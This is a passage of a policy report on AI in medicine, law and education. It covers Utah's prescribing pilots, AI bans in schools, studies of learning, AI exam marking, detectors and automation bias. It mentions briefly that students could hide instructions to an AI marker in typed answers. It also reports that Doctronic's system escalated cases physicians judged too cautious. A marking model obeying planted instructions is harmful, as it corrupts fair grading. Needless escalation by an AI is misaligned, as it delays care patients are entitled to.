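In May 2026 the state published results from the first phase. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious. At those rates, out of 1,000 requests, the system would renew about 65 prescriptions for which a physician would want more information, and send about 87 patients to a physician unnecessarily.

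Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise this figure, because apparently nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved.

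*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical licensing board, reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Matching that rate is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. But the physicians based their decisions on information the AI had collected. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might approve the renewal without knowing that anything was missing. Another clinician would have to interview some patients separately to catch such omissions.

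Utah has started an independent review, but seven months into the pilot the agreement figures still came from Doctronic's physicians. If the state had applied Legion's standard to Doctronic, neither the 91% nor the 97% would have been high enough, though the 97% would have met Nolla's standard.

About three months after launch, the office reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most "minor-to-moderate risk." Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients. Because physicians were still approving every renewal, the lack of known serious incidents is weak evidence of how safe the system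 would be without them.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since many escalations had been too cautious. Escalating fewer safe cases would save patients time, but the system would probably also escalate fewer dangerous ones. The office said it was not rushing to make the system less cautious. Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample in the second phase, which would be much lighter than the contract's review of every renewal for 1,000 patients.

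### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, goes further because the AI diagnoses patients and starts their treatment. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and upload photographs of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI then recommends a treatment and checks on the patient every week. No clinician has first examined the patient and decided that the drug is suitable, as one has when Doctronic renews a drug.

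The state compensated by choosing a condition in which mistakes usually do limited harm. Nolla's AI can prescribe only certain creams and gels, and it must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. During the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

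Accounts of the later stages differ somewhat. KSL reports that doctors review roughly the next 500 patients' cases afterwards, rather than stopping at the 500th patient, and the office describes monthly audits of at least 10% of cases rather than weekly samples. Either way, the supervised period is short, and even 100 cases without an error would be consistent with a true error rate of about 3%. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. Those tests could find common mistakes, but the first 100 patients are a better test for problems that arise only in use, such as badly lit photographs.

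### Garfield.Law

The nearest example in law is Garfield.Law, which the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized in 2025 as the first law firm in England to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, where many people cannot justify paying a lawyer. Its system can draft a letter demanding payment and prepare the court documents, but it needs the client's approval before each step.

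The regulator did not allow the system to propose case law, because it considered this a high-risk area for language models. The restriction prevents the fabricated citations that embarrassed Mata's lawyers, and does little harm to Garfield's clients. Most debt claims depend on an agreement, an invoice and proof of non-payment, so a small business rarely needs a precedent. The system could still misread the invoice or miscalculate the interest. The restriction would also make little sense for a firm that wrote appeals.

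The firm holds Garfield's authorization, and named solicitors are answerable for its work, so the regulator did not need a new kind of license, a special exam for AI or a theory of what a model can intend. Clients can complain through the same procedures as any other law firm's clients, and the firm must carry insurance. An American state could not simply copy this arrangement for ChatGPT, because OpenAI is not a law firm and has no solicitor supervising each user's case.

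### Objections to Utah's trials

In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Board members had learned of the contract only after the system was live. They argued that every prescription renewal is a clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose or may have spent years on an outdated drug.

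The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that physicians were approving every renewal. This was a good reason to continue the first phase, but it did not answer the board's objection to what would come later. The state has since set up a working group with the board and now shows it new proposals before approving them.

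The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to oppose unsupervised renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. It argued that agreement with physicians is not enough and that evaluators should also look for missed problems and worse results among particular groups of patients.

The office's best reply is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board's letter implies. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that covering doctors may approve renewals from a queue with little review, and that Utah pharmacists can give some emergency refills without a doctor's permission. But the office also concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing information matters most in the chronic diseases Doctronic handles.

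Based on this comparison, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video visit, but not require either. A requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office defended the softer rule partly by saying that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it recommended laboratory checks for blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, both of which were on the list.

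Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, objected in a commentary on the pilot that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. Stanford Law School summarizes her commentary in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and exempting AI renewals from the cap. Nolla's contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers from the start. Mello's criticism was right about the first contract, and Utah appears to have learned from it.

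Mello also warned about scope creep, in which a company gains acceptance for a modest tool and then expands it with less scrutiny. Both companies hope to expand. Doctronic would like to add injectable drugs, and Fadul would like to treat acne patients from age 13 and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary infections. Neither company can do this without a written change to its contract, so protection against scope creep depends on whether the office examines a change as closely as it would a new application.

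The commentary's last concern is that patients could miss the visits prompted by an expiring prescription, at which doctors may discover an unrelated illness. Doctronic's contract preserves some of these visits by limiting the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician.

**Who sets the standard?** Bressman supports licensing but considers Utah's version a poor substitute. He says companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and promise to study the results after they have started treating patients. The office answers that it and the licensing division must approve every benchmark. Doctronic's contract supports his criticism because it left the figures blank, but the agreements with Legion and Nolla are much more precise. Even so, one company needs 98% agreement and another 95%, and a different state might accept 90%. These differences are a good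 argument for a national standard, although Utah's trials are producing some of the evidence a national regulator would need to set one.

Bressman also questions whether Utah has the legal authority for the pilot. The state treats prescribing as medical practice, which states regulate, but Bressman argues that Doctronic's software is a medical device under FDA guidance. A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI systems to prescribe without human sign-off if the state approved. Bressman reasons that the law must be unsettled if Congress is considering such a bill. The bill had not left committee by April 2026, and the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot.

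### Licenses meant to speed entry

The Cicero Institute, a think tank, supports licensing because it thinks regulators are too slow. It argues that patients who cannot find a doctor are already being harmed, and that people will use AI for medical help whatever legislators do. Its model state bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license companies that operate clinical AI as a new kind of health care provider and allow them to diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human approving each case.

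The bill would require applicants to have malpractice insurance, a medical director and a bond of at least $50,000. The first license would normally be provisional for two years. To get a full license, the company would have to show that its system did at least as well as a reasonably careful clinician in the same field. These safeguards are stricter than those in Doctronic's contract on both insurance and performance.

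The procedures, however, favor approval. A regulator would normally have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If the regulator missed the deadline, a company that had sworn it met the minimum requirements would automatically receive a provisional license for up to 90 days. Patients could then receive care from a system that the regulator had not finished checking because it was short of staff. Letting companies challenge delays in court would deal with slow regulators at less risk to patients.

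General rules restricting what AI may do would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. Four members would be clinicians and four would be experts in fields such as AI, engineering or health administration. Those four experts could block any restriction by voting together. Cicero defends the two-thirds rule as a barrier against doctors who want to protect their income. That danger is real, but the rule offers no similar protection against members who are too friendly to the companies.

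The bill would also limit damages for pain and suffering while a company had a provisional license, unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. Patients would be told about this limit before treatment by a fully autonomous system. The limit would matter most to people who cannot claim large lost earnings, such as retired patients. The regulator could restrict a new system to certain places or a certain number of patients, but it could not apply those restrictions to seriously ill people who consented and whose physician referred them. Some of these patients may have no better option, but an error could also do this group the most harm.

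The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of state legislators that circulates model bills, has posted a version called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. A member submitted the draft, which becomes official policy only if ALEC's task force and board approve it.

Utah is considering a permanent law of its own. Its AI office posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session on November 24, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft divides clinical AI into three types. Assistive systems leave the decision to a clinician. Directive systems act before a clinician reviews the case but follow an approved protocol. Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without "meaningful review." The company would be held responsible as a health care provider and could still face malpractice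 claims.

Review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reached the patient. The after-the-fact checks in Doctronic's second phase would not qualify, because the patient may already have taken the drug by then.

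## Schools and universities: accuracy, learning and fair marking

A teacher sets an essay so that the student will learn from writing it, whereas a client who needs a correct contract may not care who drafted it. In education, it therefore matters not only whether a model's statements are true, but also whether using it stops students learning and whether software can judge their work fairly.

### What classroom standards demand

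The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, sets England's standards for classroom AI, mainly for companies that sell to schools and colleges. The standards set no limit on errors, so they don't determine whether an AI history tutor that gets one date in fifty wrong would pass. A product should "consistently perform as intended" and should not express "absolute, or unjustified confidence". Its developer should test new versions before release, and suppliers need good evidence for their claims about it.

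The standards are much more specific about learning. By default, a product should begin with hints, ask the student to try a first step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers when students rely on it instead of thinking for themselves, for example by pasting in an answer instead of writing one.

UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, published guidance in 2023 that also gives no error rate. In it, UNESCO asks governments to consider a minimum age of 13 for using AI in classrooms and sets out requirements for providers, according to UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools*. New York City's policy for 2026–27 relies on teachers. Chancellor Kamar Samuels presents the policy to families in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

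| | Accuracy | Learning | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | Must perform as intended, without unjustified confidence | Hints before answers | The supplier |
| UNESCO | No set rate | Suggested minimum age of 13 | Schools and universities validate the tools |
| New York City | Teachers answer for the accuracy of what they produce | No generative AI for students up to 8th grade | The city reviews privacy and security, but not yet teaching effectiveness |

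The missing number is understandable. As with the EU's AI Act, one figure could hardly suit every product, and it would be hard to say what counts as an error for a tool that comments on poems. But students who are just starting a subject are badly placed to notice false statements about it. Regulators could at least require suppliers to publish a measured error rate for each subject and age group where answers are clearly right or wrong.

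New York places a duty on teachers similar to the one on lawyers and doctors, and it may be just as hard to fulfill on a busy day. "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching," a paper described by FutureEd, reports on a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a Turkish private school chain. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, suspects that teachers were letting AI produce homework and lesson plans "with very minimal interaction" instead of using it to improve their own.

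England's standards are also hard to enforce. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* criticises the government for rejecting amendments that would have set clear rules for classroom technology. The Department for Education has since opened a consultation on certifying the safety of education technology and AI products, which would be closer to licensing. In November 2026 a minister, Paul Waugh, said that schools should not use AI chatbots at all, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*. The department's own standards, however, cover products including chatbots and personal tutors.

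### School systems that banned or paused AI

Norway announced a near-ban on generative AI in elementary schools in June 2026. As a general rule, pupils aged 6 to 13 should not use it, those aged 14 to 16 may use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision, and older students should learn to use it well. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that AI makes young children more likely to skip important steps in learning to read, write and do mathematics (Solsvik, 2026, *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school*). Norway's test scores had been falling, but *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn* (The Next Web) notes that nobody has shown that pupils were using AI enough to cause measurable harm.

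The two largest American school districts followed on September 2. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI, from its classes for two-year-olds through 8th grade. It covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the district's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani said children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own" and to build relationships with teachers. The city made exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English and some career courses.

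The Los Angeles school district barred its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a course in digital citizenship. The district said the restriction would last for the school year while it reviewed safeguards and how classes use AI (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). Parents and teachers had campaigned for a pause. *A summer of AI bans in schools*, also by Merod, describes public concern about students' data and well-being, and public doubt about whether AI improves learning.

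Making models more accurate would resolve few of these objections. New York's main argument is that children need practice in thinking and time with other people, though it also warns families that AI can produce inaccurate or biased information. That main argument is closer to the New South Wales court's reason for banning AI-written testimony than to any error-rate threshold.

*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that both districts banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and moved towards allowing it within a year. They plan to use the new moratoriums to decide on longer-term rules. New York will also let up to 50,000 high school students try five AI tools, and an advisory coalition will report in April 2027.

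These pilots may not produce much evidence. Campaigners told Mills Rodrigo that the policy lacks metrics for evaluating the tools, and the city says it is still developing a "limited" evaluation plan. Students will use Quill, a writing tool, for at most 15 minutes a week, or about nine hours over a 36-week school year. Any effect on learning, good or bad, would be hard to detect from so little use.

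### Does using a model stop students learning?

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, assigned nearly 1,000 students to three groups for mathematics practice. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints based on teachers' input and avoided giving the answer. Both programs ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

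PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a study of about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11, in which four 90-minute sessions covered roughly 15% of the semester's mathematics. During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When all the students then took an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group.

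The trial is strong evidence that good practice scores can hide poor learning. It does not show that hints improve learning, because students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but gained nothing measurable on the exam. GPT-4 often got the practice problems wrong, but the researchers had given GPT Tutor the correct solutions. Some of the harm from GPT Base may therefore have come from wrong answers rather than from how easily students could get answers.

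Current models rarely fail at high school mathematics, so the first cause should have mostly disappeared. The second may have grown, since a student has less reason to check a chatbot that is nearly always right. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in the effect on learning between studies using ChatGPT-4 and those using the weaker ChatGPT-3.5. Both models are old, but the result gives little support to the idea that better answers automatically lead to better learning.

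#### Trials and data from 2026

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a more favorable result from a trial at Middlebury College in Vermont. In the trial, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the laboratory sessions allowed AI, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and half forbade it. Everyone then took a test without AI and returned a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

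Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. They had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching.

Contractor and Reyes also read the ChatGPT logs. Most users asked for explanations, and they still had a gain a week later. About 9% had the model do the work, and their advantage disappeared. This comparison is weak on its own because students chose how to use the model, and because that 9% is only six or seven students if roughly half the participants were allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes found more convincing evidence in six experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some students to a more demanding way of using the same AI tool. In four of the six, those students scored higher on later tests.

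The Middlebury trial may have favored AI because students had to stay until the session was nearly over, and those with AI spent about as long on the task as those without it. At home, they might finish sooner and stop working. Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall. They cite a 2026 study of Chinese secondary students in which AI mainly harmed those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students scored equally well on exams.

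Tutors designed for a particular course may do better than a general chatbot. A trial in undergraduate physics by Kestin and colleagues found that students had larger immediate learning gains with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) compares this result with the Turkish trial and concludes that neither supports a general claim about AI tutoring. The physics tutor had structured content and teaching guidance built in, so its success is weak evidence of how well students learn with ChatGPT.

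Evidence from students' everyday work is less encouraging. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, 2026) examined ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, including 3.2 million records of students working on problems. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in 5th grade.

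College students also seemed to remember less. On supervised tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had a 60% chance of success would have a chance of about 53%. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%, and the researchers couldn't see who had used AI. Several of them work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, but it is hard to see what the company would gain from this result.

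New York's ban does not match these figures well. Study time fell most among high school students, most of whom the ban leaves out, and did not change among 5th graders, whom it covers. A supporter could answer that young children have had less access to chatbots, and that schools should act before the harm appears. That is a fair argument for caution, but not evidence that the harm has already happened.

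### Can software mark an exam?

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, said in 2024 that exam boards may not use AI as the only marker of a student's work. Its rules require a human judgment, and it was concerned about bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody could explain. This does not rule out using AI to support human examiners. New York is stricter and forbids staff to use AI for grading or decisions about a student's promotion or graduation.

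The case for AI marking begins with the weaknesses of human marking. A 2018 Ofqual study estimated that candidates in England had about a 96% chance of receiving the grade senior examiners would have given them in mathematics, but only a 52% chance in A-level English language and literature, a school-leaving exam. Software does not get tired or rush the last scripts, and students could have their results within hours. If software agreed with senior examiners more often than ordinary examiners do, banning it would give some students less accurate grades.

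Marking software can be consistently wrong. A harsh examiner affects a few hundred scripts, while a model that gives higher marks to long answers or a particular style would affect every candidate in the country, and tutors would soon teach students to write for it. A candidate could hide an instruction to the model in a typed answer. Students also need a person who can hear an appeal and explain the mark.

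An exam board could get much of the benefit of AI marking without making AI the sole marker. An examiner and a model would mark each script separately, and a senior examiner would review any script whose two marks were far apart. The first examiner should not see the model's mark before marking, because of automation bias. Comparing the marks could reveal mistakes by both the examiner and the model, although the board would still have to pay for all the human marking.

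The EU's AI Act allows AI marking but classes it as high-risk, along with software that decides admissions, assigns students to a level of education or watches for cheating during tests. These systems will have to meet the act's accuracy requirement and allow human oversight. Stan (2026), in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*, notes that the act does not cover pupils' own use of AI. It may also not cover detectors that check essays written at home, because its wording refers to cheating "during tests".

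### AI-writing detectors

A detector scores how likely it is that AI wrote a text, and the university chooses the score at which it will investigate. With a lower cut-off, the university catches more AI-written essays but also accuses more honest students. The most serious error is flagging an honest essay. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays will wrongly accuse about 100 students.

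The chance that a flagged essay was written by AI depends on how many students are cheating. Turnitin, whose detector is widely used in universities, has said that it lets about 15% of AI writing through in order to keep false positives below 1%. Suppose a university receives 10,000 honest essays and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 100. If the university also receives 1,000 AI-written essays and the detector catches 850, about one in ten of the 950 flagged essays is honest. If only 100 essays were AI-written, the detector would catch 85, and more than half of the flagged essays would be honest.

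Under the rule for confidence thresholds described earlier, a university should be 95% sure before it punishes anyone if a wrongful punishment does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Even in the first case, a flag alone justifies only about 89% confidence. Over a degree, a student who submits 40 honest essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector responds to style, so the same few students may have to defend themselves repeatedly.

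The measured error rates of AI-text detectors vary widely. In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues at Stanford, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago reported in 2025 that the best detector they tested, Pangram, had error rates close to zero on all but short texts.

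The Middlebury trial shows how hard it is to confirm such figures in a classroom. Contractor and Reyes ran Pangram on the students' essays, and it flagged 6.6% of the text from the group that was forbidden to use AI. They think this reflects some mixture of students who broke the rule, false alarms, and people who naturally write like a chatbot. Proctors supervised the room, but the researchers still couldn't tell how much of the 6.6% was a mistake, and a lecturer marking an essay written at home has much less information than they did.

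A false accusation is also difficult to disprove. Anyone can check whether a cited court case exists, but no source shows who wrote a sentence. Students can produce their drafts or editing history if they kept them. A lecturer could reasonably ask about these after seeing a detector score, but should not use the score to decide the case.

Several universities have stopped using AI detectors. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's in 2023, after calculating that a 1% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before. Australian Catholic University dropped the same tool in March 2025. The university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, most of them involving AI, and dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Curtin University, also in Australia, disabled the tool from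 January 2026. Without detectors, dishonest students may gain an advantage over honest ones unless the university also changes how it assesses students.

### Testing the person instead of the text

A university can avoid the question of who wrote an essay by watching the student write it or by asking the student to explain it. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a 2024 study, suggests that courses testing factual knowledge should perhaps return to in-person exams, and that teachers who set unsupervised work should assume students will use AI. The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, banned AI from nearly all graded assignments from the summer of 2026 but still allows it for research, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*. If students work unsupervised, a school must still detect AI use to enforce a rule like Berkeley's.

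The Middlebury results make a good case for supervised assessment. Graders rated the essays of students who had AI do the work 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. When the same students wrote without AI a week later, their essays were slightly worse than the control group's. The group was tiny, but a lecturer who marked only the first essay would have given some of the best grades to students who had learned little.

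ALEKS data show the same pattern on a much larger scale. After ChatGPT appeared, college students' odds of solving a word problem relative to graph problems rose by 85% on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. Rismanchian and colleagues also found that the time students took to answer changed only on unsupervised tests. A college that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were getting better at algebra.

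Supervised writing doesn't test all the skills that coursework does. In two hours without sources, a student can show that they understand an argument, but not that they can spend three weeks finding evidence, changing their mind and rewriting. If universities moved all their assessment into exam halls, they would stop teaching and testing some of the work that graduates do. Timed exams also favor people who write quickly.

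Schools and universities can keep the long essay and use an oral examination to test whether students understand what they submitted. A student who wrote an essay on carbon capture should be able to say why they rejected a rival explanation, or what would change if a key figure were wrong. The examiner can follow up on a vague answer, which isn't possible in a written exam. A student who used AI to understand the subject could do well, which seems right if the aim is to test learning.

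The main objection to oral exams is the time they take. A lecturer who examines 200 students for 20 minutes each needs about 67 hours, before any breaks or second examiners. Oral exams can also be unfair. Nerves, a stammer or a strong accent may lower a mark, and an examiner who can see and hear the student cannot mark anonymously. Students examined on Friday may have heard the questions from those examined on Monday. Recordings and a written marking scheme would make marking more consistent, but they add to the work.

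The same lecturer could instead question a random tenth of the class in less than seven hours. Every student would have a reason to understand what they submitted, and being called in would not imply suspicion. An honest student can forget what they wrote a month ago, so one bad interview would not prove cheating. It would be fairer to follow up with a second conversation or a short piece of supervised writing on the same subject.

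## Do human checkers catch the errors?

Requiring professionals to check a model's output protects clients, patients and readers only if they find most of the mistakes. If they do, courts, hospitals and newsrooms can let them use any model and hold them responsible for the result. If they miss a large share, there is a stronger case for testing models before use or keeping them out of some tasks.

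Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that a lawyer can't sensibly rely on a tool without knowing how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure in time. Researchers have measured how often a few legal products fail, but Williams finds that they have not measured how likely people are to catch the failures. Medicine has better evidence because researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice.

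### Clinicians given wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, those physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others, whose recommendations had no errors.

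The average understates the effect of flawed advice, because half of the advice given to the first group was sound. If those physicians did as well as the others when the advice was sound, they got only about 62% of cases right when it was flawed. The trial can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done without AI, because everyone in it had access to AI.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's answer in different forms, and the researchers left its natural mistakes in place.

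| What the radiologist saw | Cases in which GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% | 25% to 31% | No clear difference |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 35% | 63% to 80% | No clear difference |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 30% | 12.2 percentage points higher |

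The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided, so the figures somewhat overstate the model's effect. In this experiment, radiologists given a list of five repeated the model's wrong first choice more often than those given a single answer, even though the FDA's guidance favored such lists until January 2026. GPT-4 failed on different cases in each format, which may account for part of the gap.

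Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy even though they repeated almost a third of the model's wrong diagnoses. So a checker who misses many errors can still do better with AI than without it. This is a good reason to allow the tool, but it doesn't show that a doctor's review makes the output safe.

The most alarming figures come from an older experiment without a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

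Some studies have found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). They also corrected a mistake of their own in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which used a military task, found that members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

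These low rates aren't directly comparable with the radiologists' figures. The pathology study's rate is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, and the military study's apparently is too. The share of wrong advice that people accepted must have been higher than these rates.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) presents a more serious challenge. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own work. People may check more carefully when the result matters to them, in which case laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. But the Pakistani physicians and American radiologists were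 also doing something close to their normal work, and many still accepted bad advice.

### Reviewing notes, memos and news stories

Clinicians seem to do better when they correct notes than when they judge diagnoses. *For the record*, a review of software that listens to consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts of discharge notes, which found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

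The same audit found six omissions. When the six physicians wrote the notes by hand, 21 of their 36 versions left out the same items, so the items may not have mattered much. Without that comparison, a reader might have blamed the model for omissions that doctors usually make themselves.

Experiments in law have mostly graded finished work instead of counting the errors people caught. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that in a trial of 127 law students, work done with a retrieval-based legal tool contained about as many fabrications as work done without AI. Work done with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model without that retrieval system, contained 11, according to vLex's *Ready for Primetime*, which cites the study to promote the retrieval tool, which vLex sells. The students let those 11 through, but the total doesn't include any others they removed.

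A later trial at the University of Minnesota shows that reviewing AI suggestions can make good work worse. About 100 law students wrote a legal memo without AI, then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The students who wrote the strong memos presumably knew enough to reject a bad edit. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when tired or short of time, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study.

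Journalists are trained to doubt what they are told, but they may not apply that doubt to software. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), student and professional journalists made short news videos with an AI tool. An editor later found 15 major errors and traced 11 of them to the AI. The journalists had accepted these 11 errors and left them in the videos they filmed.

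Errors also survive in published work. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a manual review of 100 articles that a detector had classed as AI-generated and 100 it had classed as human-written. At least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or wrong statistic, appeared in 41% of the articles classed as AI-generated and 5% of the others. Some of these newspapers may have published the text without human review, so the study can't distinguish careless checking from no checking.

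### Why people miss them

The most common explanation is that fluent, confident text looks as if someone has already checked it. A junior colleague often writes clumsily when unsure, but a language model's text gives no such signal. This explanation is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no study that tested it directly.

In the radiology experiment, radiologists copied a wrong diagnosis somewhat more often when the explanation was also wrong. This may be because a correct description of the scan can conflict with a wrong diagnosis, which an attentive reader can notice. If the model misdescribes the scan in a way that fits its diagnosis, the reader has to look at the image to find the error.

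People also check less when checking is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labeling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that users defer more to software as its output becomes harder to confirm.

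Lawyers are therefore likely to catch invented cases more often than misrepresented ones. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis might reply that the courts are split and cite a case. The case would be real, but a lawyer who read it might find that the tool had misrepresented it.

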